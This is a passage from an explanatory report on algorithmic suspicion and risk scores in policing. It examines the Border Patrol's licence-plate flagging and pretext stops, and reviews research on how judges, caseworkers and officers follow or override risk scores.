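The Border Patrol is part of Customs and Border Protection (CBP), an agency of the Department of Homeland Security. In the Associated Press investigation *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns*, Tau and Burke (2025) found that the Border Patrol monitors the journeys of millions of drivers nationwide for signs of smuggling. They interviewed eight former officials with direct knowledge of the programme and read thousands of pages of court and government documents.

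### From number plate to request

Cameras photograph the number plates of passing vehicles, and software converts each photograph into text tied to a location. CBP got authorisation for a domestic programme in 2017, and the Border Patrol has also used plate readers run by other federal agencies, local police and private companies. The Border Patrol had access for a time to at least 1,600 readers in 22 states through one company, Flock Safety.

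According to former officials, the agency searches these records for "abnormal" routes, and its algorithm can flag an unusual pattern for a person to inspect. Drivers have attracted suspicion by using back roads, renting a car or making a short trip to the border region. Tau and Burke couldn't find out how the algorithm defines an odd route or a quick turnaround. It also isn't publicly known whether the algorithm produces a score.

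An agent who wants a vehicle stopped contacts local police, and a local officer then stops it for a traffic offence. Police call these "whisper" or "wall" stops, because they wall off the tip from the official reason for the stop. In Texas, some of these requests were made in a WhatsApp group called Northwest Highway. Tau and Burke obtained more than 70 pages of the group's messages from mid-2025, in which federal agents and sheriffs' deputies traded tips based on little more than someone's quick trip to the border and back.

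Messages, police reports and sworn testimony document the requests to local police, but there is less evidence about the software. A CBP budget request describes a system that checks plates against lists of vehicles of interest and helps to identify suspicious travel patterns. In a federal court document from California, a Border Patrol agent acknowledged singling out a car through "targeted analysis on vehicles exhibiting suspicious travel patterns". Neither statement makes clear whether software or a person detected the pattern first.

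### Four drivers

Tau and Burke describe two Texas stops in detail. *A Secretive DHS 'Predictive Policing' Unit is Analyzing Americans' Financial Habits* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, reports a third, in Montana. *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over* (Stanley, 2026), published by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), tells the story of a woman on a road trip.

| Driver | Offence the officer cited | What police found | Evidence that a flag came first |
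|---|---|---|---|
| Alek Schott, Texas, 2022 | Drifting out of his lane | Nothing | Court records and the deputy's testimony |
| Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, Texas, 2025 | Driving at 50 mph in a 45 mph zone | Thousands of dollars in cash, no contraband | Police and court records |
| Grace Knowles, on the way to Florida, 2025 | Staying too long in the left lane | She describes no search | Her account of what the officer told her |
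| Kyle Olson, Montana, 2026 | Obstructed number plate | Cannabis products | A Border Patrol analyst's written statement |

Federal agents knew that Schott had driven from Houston to Carrizo Springs, stayed overnight in a hotel about 80 miles from the border, and gone to a business meeting with a female colleague. Plate readers could have recorded his route but are unlikely to have shown whom he met, so the agents probably had other sources. It isn't clear that an algorithm played any part in choosing him.

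Olson's case is the best documented. Matthew Phelps, an analyst in a Predictive Intelligence Targeting Team, wrote that law enforcement systems held information "suggesting financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity". Banks already have to report suspicious transactions to the government, so he may have been reading a report that a bank had filed. His sentence doesn't establish that the government is feeding bank records in bulk to an algorithm, as Techdirt's *Predictive policing* concludes, though that may be true. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* notes that Phelps also reviewed Olson's criminal history, and that CBP wouldn't tell 404 Media what financial activity it monitors or whether it obtains warrants.

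Knowles's case is the least certain. She says the officer told her he was with the FBI and that a scan of her plate had revealed "suspicious travel patterns". Stanley says only that the Border Patrol programme may have been behind the stop. He also writes that a surveillance system had decided her travel was suspicious, but the officer showed her a map of where cameras had photographed her car and could have drawn that conclusion from it himself.

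If her account is accurate, the officer drew a bad inference even though he could see the data. He thought she was lying about having been in New Orleans because the system had no record of her car there, but the cameras might have missed it. He relaxed after she showed him a pamphlet from a whiskey museum in the city.

### What each person knows and can refuse

The analyst sees the most data and is best placed to discard a bad flag. Phelps, at least, looked at more than one kind of record. But CBP doesn't publish how many flags its staff discard, so outsiders can't judge how strict this review is. An analyst also faces few of the consequences of a mistake. Phelps described his message to the Montana Highway Patrol as part of "general interdiction efforts" (intercepting smuggled goods), and another agency's officer had to justify the stop.

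That officer, Sergeant James Beck, wrote that Phelps had told him about a vehicle with "indicators of possible narcotics trafficking", according to The New Republic's *Secret DHS Unit Pulling People Over Based on Their Financial Data*. If Beck heard nothing more, he didn't know why the analyst was suspicious and couldn't have considered whether the payments had an innocent explanation, such as Olson's job on a licensed cannabis farm in California. Joel Babb, the deputy who stopped Schott, testified that federal agents watch travel patterns. He said, "I just know that they have a lot of toys," which suggests he had only a vague idea of their methods.

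Local officers can probably refuse these requests, which read more like tips than orders. Their departments have some reason to cooperate, though, because a federal grant programme called Operation Stonegarden pays for plate readers and for overtime on Border Patrol priorities. It gave out $342 million over four years. A deputy who doubts a request also has little basis for refusing it, because the one-line message comes with no file to check. The English officers whom Marciniak interviewed could open the files behind a score and find that an arrest shouldn't have counted.

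A driver can refuse to let police search the car, but the ACLU of Maine points out that intimidated people often agree, and that officers can use a drug dog's reaction to justify a search without consent. Gutierrez Lugo consented, and police arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because of the cash, which his supervisor said had come from customers. Prosecutors never charged him and eventually dropped their attempt to keep the money and the vehicle. His employer estimates that it spent $20,000 on legal fees.

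### Reasonable suspicion and the pretext stop

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches and seizures. Reason's *The 5th Circuit rejects qualified immunity for cops who searched a driver* (2026) explains that under *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), police may stop someone they reasonably suspect of involvement in crime. Reasonable suspicion requires specific facts rather than a hunch, but it is a lower standard than probable cause, which police need for an arrest.

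An overnight business trip to a town near the border would be a weak basis for reasonable suspicion, since many people make such trips. If a deputy stopped a car only because the Border Patrol asked, a court could examine what the Border Patrol knew. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Hensley* (1985) that police may rely on another department's bulletin if the issuing department had reasonable suspicion.

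In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that police may stop a car for a traffic offence even if they are using it as a pretext to investigate something else. A judge reviewing Olson's stop can therefore decide whether it was lawful by asking only whether something obstructed his number plate, without considering whether his finances were suspicious or the flag was well founded. Officers rarely have to wait long for an offence. Babb said of the Texas traffic code that "there's thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for".

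The flag can still matter if police extend the stop. Under *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015), they can't prolong a traffic stop to wait for a drug dog unless they have reasonable suspicion of another crime. A tinted plate cover doesn't meet that standard, but an officer might cite the driver's nervousness or confused answers without mentioning the tip.

Defence lawyers can challenge a flag only if they find out about it. Babb testified that his reports typically referred to a tip with the phrase "subsequent to prior knowledge". Former officials said the Border Patrol had proposed dropping charges rather than reveal details of its hidden cameras. Eric Loomis, by contrast, knew that his judge had seen a risk score. Olson learned about the analyst through discovery, the process in which prosecutors hand over evidence to the defence. Drivers whom police search and release face no prosecution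 and so get no discovery, so the people wrongly flagged are the least likely to find out.

### CBP's safeguards and the missing results

CBP told Tau and Burke that a "stringent, multi-layered policy framework", federal law and constitutional protections govern its use of plate readers. It told 404 Media that its analysis complies with privacy protections and oversight requirements. It declined to describe its methods or targeting criteria, saying disclosure could compromise investigations and endanger agents and the public.

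A good argument for keeping the criteria from the public is that smugglers would change their routes and turnaround times if they knew which ones triggered a flag. That argument doesn't apply to a judge, who could examine the criteria in private.

At least one safeguard seems not to have worked as CBP described. A 2017 policy document said agents might hide cameras for a set period during an investigation and remove them afterwards. Tau and Burke report that some cameras have become permanent. When an AP photographer visited more than two dozen sites named in Arizona permit applications, most of the hidden equipment was still there.

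No public figures show how often the flags are right. One former agent in California said he found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious. A former official from a different sector knew of no successful seizure based solely on plate patterns. After finding nothing in Schott's car, Babb remarked that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". Schott's lawyers took this to mean that most of the department's searches find nothing, but it was an offhand comment, not a count.

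A low success rate wouldn't be surprising. Suppose 100 cars in a million carry contraband, and software flags 80 of them along with one in 1,000 of the innocent cars. It would flag about 1,080 cars, of which about 1,000 would be innocent, so only about 7% of the flagged cars would carry contraband. A careful analyst could raise that share by discarding most of the false alarms, but without CBP's records, nobody outside the agency can tell whether its analysts do this.

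### Whether software now supplies the suspicion

*'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) argues that software is starting to replace the evidence of wrongdoing that police should need before they act against someone. Laperruque works on surveillance at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group in Washington. An algorithm can flag someone as suspicious because their travel or spending resembles a pattern, although nobody has seen them do anything wrong. Police then give a different reason for the stop. Lawyers call this parallel construction, which means building a second trail of evidence that hides where an investigation began. As a result, courts don't get to test the software's basis for flagging the person.

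Stanley (2025) had raised a similar concern when Flock began offering police an analysis of suspicious movements. Police have long used plate readers to look for cars they already had a reason to find. Greenwood (2026), in *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law*, gives stolen vehicles as an example. An officer can check a match with a list of stolen cars, but nobody can check at the roadside whether a route is "suspicious".

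One reply is that police have always acted on tips. If an informant says a black pickup is carrying drugs, a deputy may follow it and stop it for speeding, and few people would say the informant made the decision. The deputy still needs lawful grounds for the stop and further grounds for a search. A former Border Patrol official similarly told Tau and Burke that the programme was like a more sophisticated version of the hunches agents used to develop from experience before finding a legal reason to pull someone over.

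This reply is right about the law and exposes a weakness in Laperruque's argument. He defines synthetic suspicion as AI creating the justification for police action, but the legal justification for stopping Olson was his number plate. Laperruque also describes the Border Patrol's system as flagging vehicles "to be pulled over", which leaves out the people who inspect the flags and decide whether to pass them on.

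The reply is much weaker, though, as a defence of the officer's independence. Driving at 50 mph in a 45 mph zone is grounds for a stop but not evidence of smuggling. Most drivers on a long journey commit some minor offence, so requiring police to observe one before a stop does little to protect them. The flag determines which of these drivers police stop, and it can affect how officers treat them afterwards. Few people driving slightly over the limit would expect questions about their route and a search by federal agents.

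Software can also compare the journeys of millions of cars, far more than an agent acting on hunches could watch. If a case depends on an informant's tip, a court can ask how the informant knew and whether earlier tips were accurate. The same questions make sense for an algorithm, and its records might make them easier to answer, but nobody has to ask them when a traffic offence justifies the stop.

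### Lawsuits and calls for an inquiry

Shortly after the AP investigation, OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025) reported that Senator Ed Markey had written to CBP for details. Institute for Justice's *Public Interest Law Firm That Uncovered Federal Border Surveillance Scheme* (2025) records that Markey urged CBP to "immediately cease" using plate readers and predictive algorithms to monitor individual Americans. Flock said it had paused its pilot programmes with CBP "for now". In October 2026, the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *CBP's Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data* was still calling on lawmakers to act. As of early December, there seemed to be no new federal rule and no court ruling on the programme itself.

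In September 2026 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi allowed a lawsuit to continue against two Louisiana officers who said that a driver had failed to signal, although dashcam video showed his indicator blinking. The court held that the law already clearly forbade officers to stop someone without reasonable suspicion and then make up a violation. The case did not involve the Border Patrol, but the same rule would apply to a deputy acting on a Border Patrol tip.

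Days later, on 28 September, a federal jury found Bexar County liable for the stop of Alek Schott. His lawyers announced the verdict in *Federal Jury Strikes Down Texas Sheriff's Surveillance-Driven Traffic Stop Program* (Institute for Justice, 2026), a title that suggests a broader victory than he won. According to *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* (Putman, 2026), the verdict centred on evidence that Schott hadn't committed the traffic violation and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom. His original complaint named the county, its sheriff and two deputies as defendants, but not the Border Patrol (Institute for Justice, *Original Complaint for Declaratory, Injunctive, and Retrospective Relief*, 2023).

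The verdict gives counties a reason to stop deputies from inventing offences. It offers much less to someone like Gutierrez Lugo, whom police recorded driving 5 mph over the limit, because a deputy who receives a baseless flag can still follow the car until the driver commits a real offence.

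## How people change their decisions when shown a risk score

Researchers have run very few experiments that show working police officers a risk score and measure how their decisions change. Durham hid HART's forecasts from its sergeants, and Marciniak relied on seven officers' accounts of their own habits. The better evidence comes from laboratory volunteers, bail judges, child protection workers and parole staff. Only some of their work is close to what police do with scores.

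### Volunteers judging bail cases

For *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 554 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated how likely each was to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. Courts had released all of these defendants, so Green and Chen knew the actual outcomes.

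Just over half the participants also saw an estimate from a machine-learning model, which Green and Chen built to resemble the tools used in American courts. The model was about as accurate as the average police tool in Burghart's review.

Participants earned more for more accurate estimates. Each estimate scored one point minus the square of the error, so someone who put the risk at 30% scored 0.91 if the defendant behaved and 0.51 if not.

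| | Average points | Defendants who behaved but were rated likely to offend |
|---|---|---|
| Participants without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| Participants with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The model alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Seeing the score helped participants, but they would have done even better by copying it. The standard was also not high. About 30% of the defendants in the full data broke the terms of their release. If the rate was similar in the experiment, someone who entered 30% for every defendant would have averaged about 0.79.

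To measure the score's influence, Green and Chen compared estimates for the same defendants from participants who saw the score and participants who didn't. On average, the estimates of those who saw it were 61% of the way from the other group's estimate to the model's. For example, if people without the score estimated 30% and the model's estimate was 50%, people with the score would estimate about 42%.

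When the model's estimate was higher than their own, participants moved their estimates 68% of the way toward it for Black defendants and 54% for white defendants. When it was lower, race made no difference. The absolute gap was small, with an average increase of 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants. Participants also went above the model's estimate for 30% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants. Much of this second gap seems to come from participants double counting earlier arrests and convictions, which the model had already included and which were more common among the Black defendants.

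More confident participants tended to perform worse, and participants' opinions of the model's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on their 25 cases. But they could tell fairly well how much the model had influenced them. If officers are similar, their accounts of how much they rely on a score may be more trustworthy than their accounts of whether it helps.

The experiment is a harsh test of human judgement, though. The profiles contained only the facts the model used, plus race and gender, so participants had almost nothing useful to add, whereas a custody sergeant can talk to the suspect and check other databases. The participants also had no training and did not have to answer for their mistakes.

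### Kentucky's judges and the cost of a mistake

In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk assessment when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Megan Stevenson's 2018 study, which Green and Chen summarise, found that the tool recommended immediate release without a money payment for 90% of defendants. The share released on those terms rose only slightly, to 35%, far less than the recommendations would have suggested, and then fell back towards its earlier level.

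Judges did respond to the policy's recommendation against money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Before the policy took effect in June 2011, they could already see each defendant's risk level, but it came with no advice. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk cases, which got no such recommendation, and found that the recommendation made decisions without money bail about 50% more common.

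Part of that rise came from judges who had ignored the risk level before and now had to consider it. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, Albright attributes a 30% to 40% rise to the recommendation alone, for cases near the line between moderate and high risk. The effect appeared even where judges learned nothing new from the risk level. Among people charged with minor offences who had none of the tool's risk factors, decisions without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points.

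Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame judges would face for a mistake. A judge who releases someone on their own initiative takes all the blame if that person commits a crime, but one who follows a recommendation can share it with whoever designed the recommendation. The results fit this explanation, but Albright didn't observe the judges' reasons, and some may have taken the recommendation as a sign of what the state wanted.

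The two studies are compatible, since a recommendation can influence many judges even if most defendants still don't get the recommended release. The findings on race differ more. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities. But an earlier paper by Albright found that the detention gap between Black and white defendants widened, partly because judges overrode low and moderate ratings more often when the defendant was Black, as De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova note in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020).

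The officers Marciniak interviewed also feared blame, but it made them more inclined to act on high scores. In Kentucky, fear of blame helped defendants, because judges who were lenient could point to the recommendation if criticised. A domestic abuse grade isn't formally a recommendation, but it has much the same effect once a force attaches a referral or a set of measures to it.

The closest evidence from a law enforcement agency also suggests that recommendations influence decisions. Albright cites Hausman's 2024 study of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, where release rates halved after the agency removed release recommendations from its risk tool. The agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to removing the recommendations.

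### Most judges override badly, and a few do it well

Kentucky's judges often ignored the tool, which would improve decisions if they had useful information that the tool lacked. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested whether judges in a large mid-Atlantic city had such information in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2022). Those judges departed from the tool's recommendation in about 12% of cases where it recommended release and in more than half of those where it recommended detention.

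A judge may override the tool because they are stricter or more lenient than its designers, or because they think the score is wrong for that defendant. Only the second kind of override tests the judge's skill, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss court or are arrested again. If releasing the 80 defendants with the lowest scores would have led to only 12 such failures, the judge's overrides resulted in two more.

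Nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. Defendants came before different judges more or less at random, so the researchers could use the records of lenient judges to estimate how the people detained by stricter judges would have behaved. Without this estimate, the data would be consistent with any share of judges, from none to 98%, doing worse than the tool.

When judges overrode the risk tool in deciding whether to release defendants, 90% of them did worse than the tool. Overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had overridden the tool at random. The other 10% did better than the tool and also reduced the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk.

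The skilled judges had about as much experience as the others and overrode the tool about as often, in similar cases, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. This finding comes from a single court with about 60 judges, and it doesn't establish that police work makes anyone worse at these decisions.

The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information that the tool lacked. The skilled judges apparently drew on useful facts, such as a defendant's strong local ties, which a defence lawyer might mention. The other judges were more easily swayed by events unrelated to the case. They detained more low-risk people after hearing that an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

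Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier found a similar split among English police officers. The comparison has limits, because bail judges in this city may consider only whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. A domestic abuse supervisor also has to consider how bad an attack would be and what protection the victim wants, so an override that looks like a poor prediction could still be a sensible decision.

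### When the score itself was wrong

An accidental experiment took place in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on the child protection hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would later be taken into care or reported again. If the score for going into care was 18 or more, the screen labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

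The county later discovered that some database queries were returning zeros, as though a family had no record of a particular kind, so some screeners saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones screeners had seen. Most of the errors were small.

The tool changed which reports screeners chose to investigate. They still investigated about 45% of reports, roughly what the county had staff for. Among cases that should have carried the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% before the tool to 71% after it.

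Screeners did not always follow the mandatory label. They investigated 66% of all the cases that carried it and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They rejected the mistaken label in the other 43%, even though doing so meant going to a supervisor. Some of the families they investigated after a mistaken label may have needed a visit anyway.

Screeners were better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. These choices seem to have been good, because when social workers visited the families, they opened a case for more than half of those with an underestimated score, compared with 15% of the others in that range. Scores that were too high made much less difference to what screeners did, except at the very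 top of the scale.

Bushway, Owens and Piehl found the opposite pattern in a 2012 study of Maryland judges who received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, the judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences. Which errors people catch may depend on which mistake they fear most. A screener fears leaving a child in danger, and a police officer grading the risk in a domestic abuse case probably has a similar fear for the victim.

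The Allegheny results are encouraging, but the screeners had unusual advantages. They had heard or read the allegation, which the score didn't reflect, and they could open the records that the tool was misreading. They had also all learned to do the job without a score. An officer who joins a force after it adopts a tool won't have had that practice. However, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), another study of the same fault, found no evidence that more experienced screeners were better at compensating for wrong scores.

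It is also unclear how much the screeners were correcting the tool. If the phone call described a child in obvious danger, they would have investigated whatever the score was, and may not have noticed that the score was wrong. The recalculated scores also included some details that changed as a case developed, such as who the alleged abuser was, so they weren't always what the tool would have shown that day if it had been working correctly.

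### How caseworkers explain away a score

The Allegheny records contain decisions but not the reasons for them. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues got much closer to the reasons in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026) by transcribing 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. Small teams discussed each of 207 reports about children for about 12 minutes and decided which to investigate. For a randomly chosen subset of reports, the team formed an initial view before seeing a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would go into care within two years.

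When the score matched their own view, the teams accepted it without question and moved on. Scores in the middle of the scale annoyed people, because the team had to say yes or no and a 12 didn't favor either answer. One caseworker called it "a very neutral number for me". The screen also showed what share of children with that score had gone into care, but nobody discussed that figure.

The teams talked most about scores that contradicted them, usually to explain why those scores were wrong. They said a score relied too much on a family's history, gave too much weight to things like alcohol, or missed the context. After closing a case with a score of 19, one team reasoned that the concerns were in the past and the agency had already looked into them.

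Some of these objections were sound. The tool used no information from the current report, so its score couldn't reflect an injury the child had just suffered. Other objections were guesses, such as several caseworkers' assumption that a parent's criminal record had raised the score. The tool didn't use parents' criminal records. A score of 19 also doesn't prove that the team was wrong to close the case, since only 35% of children with the maximum score went into care within two years.

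Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In both, the team was about to close the case but reconsidered after seeing a high score (16 in one case, 20 in the other). Across all the reports, scores were not significantly associated with decisions. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect, and the recordings were made soon after the county introduced the tool, when one caseworker admitted not having read the training materials.

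This looks like the reverse of automation bias, but it isn't obviously better. A team that accepts every score it agrees with and finds reasons to reject the rest will learn very little from the tool. The order of events probably mattered too, because the teams had discussed the case and formed a view before they saw the score, while an officer who sees the grade as soon as the case opens has no earlier view to defend.

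### Larger trials in child protection

Two larger experiments found more benefit than the Douglas County transcripts suggest. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) covers 4,681 cases in which the teams deciding whether to investigate were randomly given or denied access to a score. According to the summary in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026), the agency's interventions became more accurate and hospitals reported fewer child injuries.

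*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who saw a score alongside the usual records arranged more services and foster placements for the children at highest risk, and changed little for the others. Fewer reports of maltreatment followed, and there was no sign that the score widened racial disparities. This is probably the most hopeful result for police forces, because DARAT would work in a very similar way, with a supervisor reviewing a file with a score beside it. But a county can offer a family services, while a custody officer can do little about a high score except keep someone locked up.

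Haim and Vaithianathan's own study is harder to rely on. In a large county in the western United States, a technical quirk let teams display a score in morning meetings but not afternoon meetings. Haim and Vaithianathan report that the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk cases and to choose a less intrusive kind of investigation more often, but that these effects faded over time even as staff consulted the score more.

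The design would be good if the researchers could compare mornings with afternoons both before and after the tool arrived. They say in one part of the paper that they did, and in another that unreliable timestamps made this impossible. After the tool arrived, morning teams investigated 48% of cases and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk score was the same, so the teams or their cases must have differed in ways the score didn't capture. The estimated reduction for low-risk cases also shrinks, from about 14 percentage points to 9, once the analysis accounts for factors such as the supervisor and the type of allegation. Vaithianathan works at the Auckland research centre that helped develop Douglas County's very similar tool.

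Teams investigated more often when a case just crossed from "high", shown in orange, to "very high", shown in red, even though the underlying risk on either side of that line was almost identical. The county had not told them what to do at each level. This fits well with Albright's findings, but it is only suggestive, because the other colour changes had no such effect and one seemed to have the opposite effect.

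The average effect of predictive tools looks small. Eiermann (2024) studied 121 counties in eight states and found that the share of investigated children with confirmed maltreatment fell by about 1% after agencies adopted the tools. That average could include both counties where staff used the score well and counties where they ignored it.

### What overrides do to accuracy

*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) is the largest study of overrides and covers 259,571 people under federal supervision in the United States, on probation or after prison. Officers score each person on 15 factors, and the total determines which of four risk levels the person is assigned. An officer who thinks the level is wrong can ask a supervisor to approve a different one. The study found overrides in 10.6% of cases, nearly all of them to a higher risk level.

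They then checked who was arrested again within two years. The table covers people whose risk level an officer changed. It gives the chance that a person who was arrested again had a higher level than a person who was not. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Reason for the override | Tool's original level | Officer's level |
|---|---|---|
| Policy on sex offences | 66% | 51% |
| Other policies, such as on persistent violence | 63% | 60% |
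| Officer's own discretion | 67% | 63% |
| All overrides | 67% | 56% |

Most of the damage came from the policy on sex offences, under which officers moved nearly everyone to the top level, so the level could no longer distinguish between them. Changes officers made at their own discretion did less damage. The most common reason for these was a drug or alcohol problem, which the tool already counted.

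Of the people whom officers moved to the highest level for any reason, 17% were arrested again, compared with 19% of everyone in the study. But people at the highest level get the closest supervision, which may have prevented some arrests. Cohen and colleagues reply that the overall arrest rate was the same under the original levels and the new ones. This doesn't answer the objection, because both groupings contained the same people, so the overall rate couldn't have changed. Their measure also counts every new arrest equally, while an officer may have raised someone's level because a new offence, though unlikely, would be terrible.

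Overrides that lower the risk level don't seem to improve predictions either. In a Canadian study of 3,646 people that Cohen and colleagues cite, most overrides were downward, and they made predictions worse.

Some evidence from Georgia suggests that closer supervision reduces arrests. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examined 8,352 people on parole whose risk scores were close to the cutoff between two levels of supervision. When officers chose stricter supervision than the tool recommended, the share of people arrested within three years was 5 to 8 percentage points lower. When they chose lighter supervision, there was no clear difference in arrests, which suggests that they saved some effort without doing much harm.

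If that is right, officers can make a tool's predictions look worse while making the public safer. But officers didn't choose at random whom to supervise more strictly. Assamidanov and Powell argue that officers chose the more dangerous people, so the true benefit must be even larger. Their own figures cast doubt on this. The people who got stricter supervision had more violence on their records, but they were also slightly older and had fewer arrests for drugs, property crime and felonies overall. They may have been less likely to be arrested again whatever the officer did. Powell also worked for the department that supervised them.

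### When people follow a score and when they resist

Psychologists have long studied automation bias in aircraft cockpits and medical diagnosis. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that in those jobs the person could in principle find the relevant fact, such as a failing engine or a tumour. When the task is to predict what someone will do, researchers more often see algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust a tool after seeing it make mistakes. Every tool that predicts behaviour regularly makes mistakes, so its users often have reason to distrust it.

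Most police risk scores predict behaviour. Vehicle flags are closer to diagnosis, because the car either contains drugs or doesn't. The cockpit research may therefore apply better to a deputy at the roadside than to a custody sergeant. The table sorts the other conditions that seem to matter.

| Condition | What people tend to do | Evidence | Similar situation in policing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool recommends an action and shares the blame | Follow | Albright on Kentucky judges | An officer who fears an inquiry after ignoring a high score |
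| Departing from the tool takes extra effort | Follow more often, though far from always | De-Arteaga and colleagues on the mandatory label | A screen that asks for reasons only when the officer disagrees |
| The work is complex and rushed | Follow more often | Earlier research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review | A supervisor with a long queue of cases |
| The score is in the middle of the scale | Ignore it | Eiermann and colleagues | A medium domestic abuse grade |
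| The person has already formed a view | Accept a score that agrees and explain away one that doesn't | Eiermann and colleagues | A sergeant who has interviewed the suspect |
| The person can see records that contradict the score | Resist, especially when the score is too low | De-Arteaga and colleagues | Officers who can open the files behind a score |

Several of these conditions could lie behind the 95% of cases in which Spanish officers reportedly keep VioGén's level.

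Following the score improves decisions when the tool works properly and the person has little to add. This was true of most of Green and Chen's volunteers and apparently of most judges in the mid-Atlantic city, who would have released safer defendants if they had followed the tool's ranking. But Allegheny's tool malfunctioned, and if screeners had copied every score, they would have closed many cases in which a child needed help.

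Resisting a risk score improves decisions when the person knows something specific and relevant that the score leaves out. The skilled judges seem to have had such knowledge, as did the screeners who had the right records. Resistance makes decisions worse when it rests on facts already included in the score or on a frightening recent case. Officers can't easily tell which kind of reason they have, since the volunteers who felt surest of their estimates were, on average, the least accurate.

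## Testing and protecting the officer's own judgement

Officers can't reliably tell how well they use a score, so a force has to measure their use of it. The agreement rate, which forces and their critics both tend to cite, can't show whether a tool is advisory.

### Why 95% agreement settles little

A force can't tell from its log alone how many decisions a tool changed. Suppose officers match the tool's grade in 95 of 100 cases. The tool changed at least 3 decisions if they would have matched it in 92 of those cases without seeing it, and at least 35 if they would have matched it in only 60.

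These figures are minimums because seeing a score can also lead officers to depart from it. An officer who was leaning towards medium may see "medium", distrust it and enter high. If officers would have matched the tool in 92 cases unaided, they would have departed from it in 8, and after seeing it they departed in 5. The tool may have changed only 3 decisions if all 5 were among the original 8, but it changed 13 if none were. With 60 unaided matches, the range is 35 to 45 changed decisions.

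Spain's 95% agreement rate could mean that VioGén changes officers' judgements very little or a great deal, because nobody recorded how often officers would have agreed with it unaided. Durham measured this for HART and found 56% agreement. If Durham had then shown its sergeants the forecasts and agreement had risen to 95%, HART would have changed at least 39 judgements in every 100.

Even with that figure, a force wouldn't know whether the changes were good. Officers who changed 35 decisions may have stopped thinking for themselves, or the tool may have alerted them to 35 dangers they had missed. To find out which, the force would have to track what happened to the people concerned.

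### Measuring a tool's influence

The most direct way to test an officer's judgement is to record it before the score appears. The officer enters a risk grade, the software locks it and displays the score, and the officer enters a final grade. The force can then count how often officers change their grades and later check which grade was the better forecast. But an officer who has already entered "medium" may want to defend it, so this count probably understates how much the score would sway someone who saw it on opening the case.

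A force can test how a risk score affects officers' decisions by calculating it for every case but hiding it in some, chosen at random. The two groups of cases should be alike on average, so any difference in decisions beyond chance comes from seeing the score, and a difference in later violence would show whether seeing it helped. Grimon and Mills tested a child protection score this way. A force would need roughly 1,000 cases in each group to reliably detect a rise from 92% to 95% in how often officers' decisions agree with the score, but a few dozen would be enough to detect a rise from 60% to 95%.

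One objection is that some victims would go without a warning the force could have given. This holds only if the tool helps, which the force is trying to find out, but the objection gets stronger as evidence of a benefit builds up. A force still introducing a tool could instead switch it on one unit at a time, in random order.

Comparing cases just above and below a threshold can show how a risk label affects officers' decisions without hiding the score from them. If a score of 29 counts as low risk and 30 as medium, people with those scores are nearly alike, so a jump in detentions at 30 comes mostly from the label. The result applies only to people near the threshold. The comparison also fails if officers can move a score across the threshold, as Spanish officers could by answering a borderline question differently.

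All three comparisons can miss people whose cases no officer opens. To find them, a force has to give a random sample of unflagged cases to an experienced officer who doesn't know the scores. In the invented domestic abuse example with the threshold at 30, violence recurred in 25 of the 700 unflagged cases, so a sample of 140 would include about five of those 25. The officer would spend most of the time on cases in which nothing further happened, so a busy force could easily drop the check. But it might have found the exploited girls in Bristol who, according to one worker, never came up.

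### Judging first, seeing the score second

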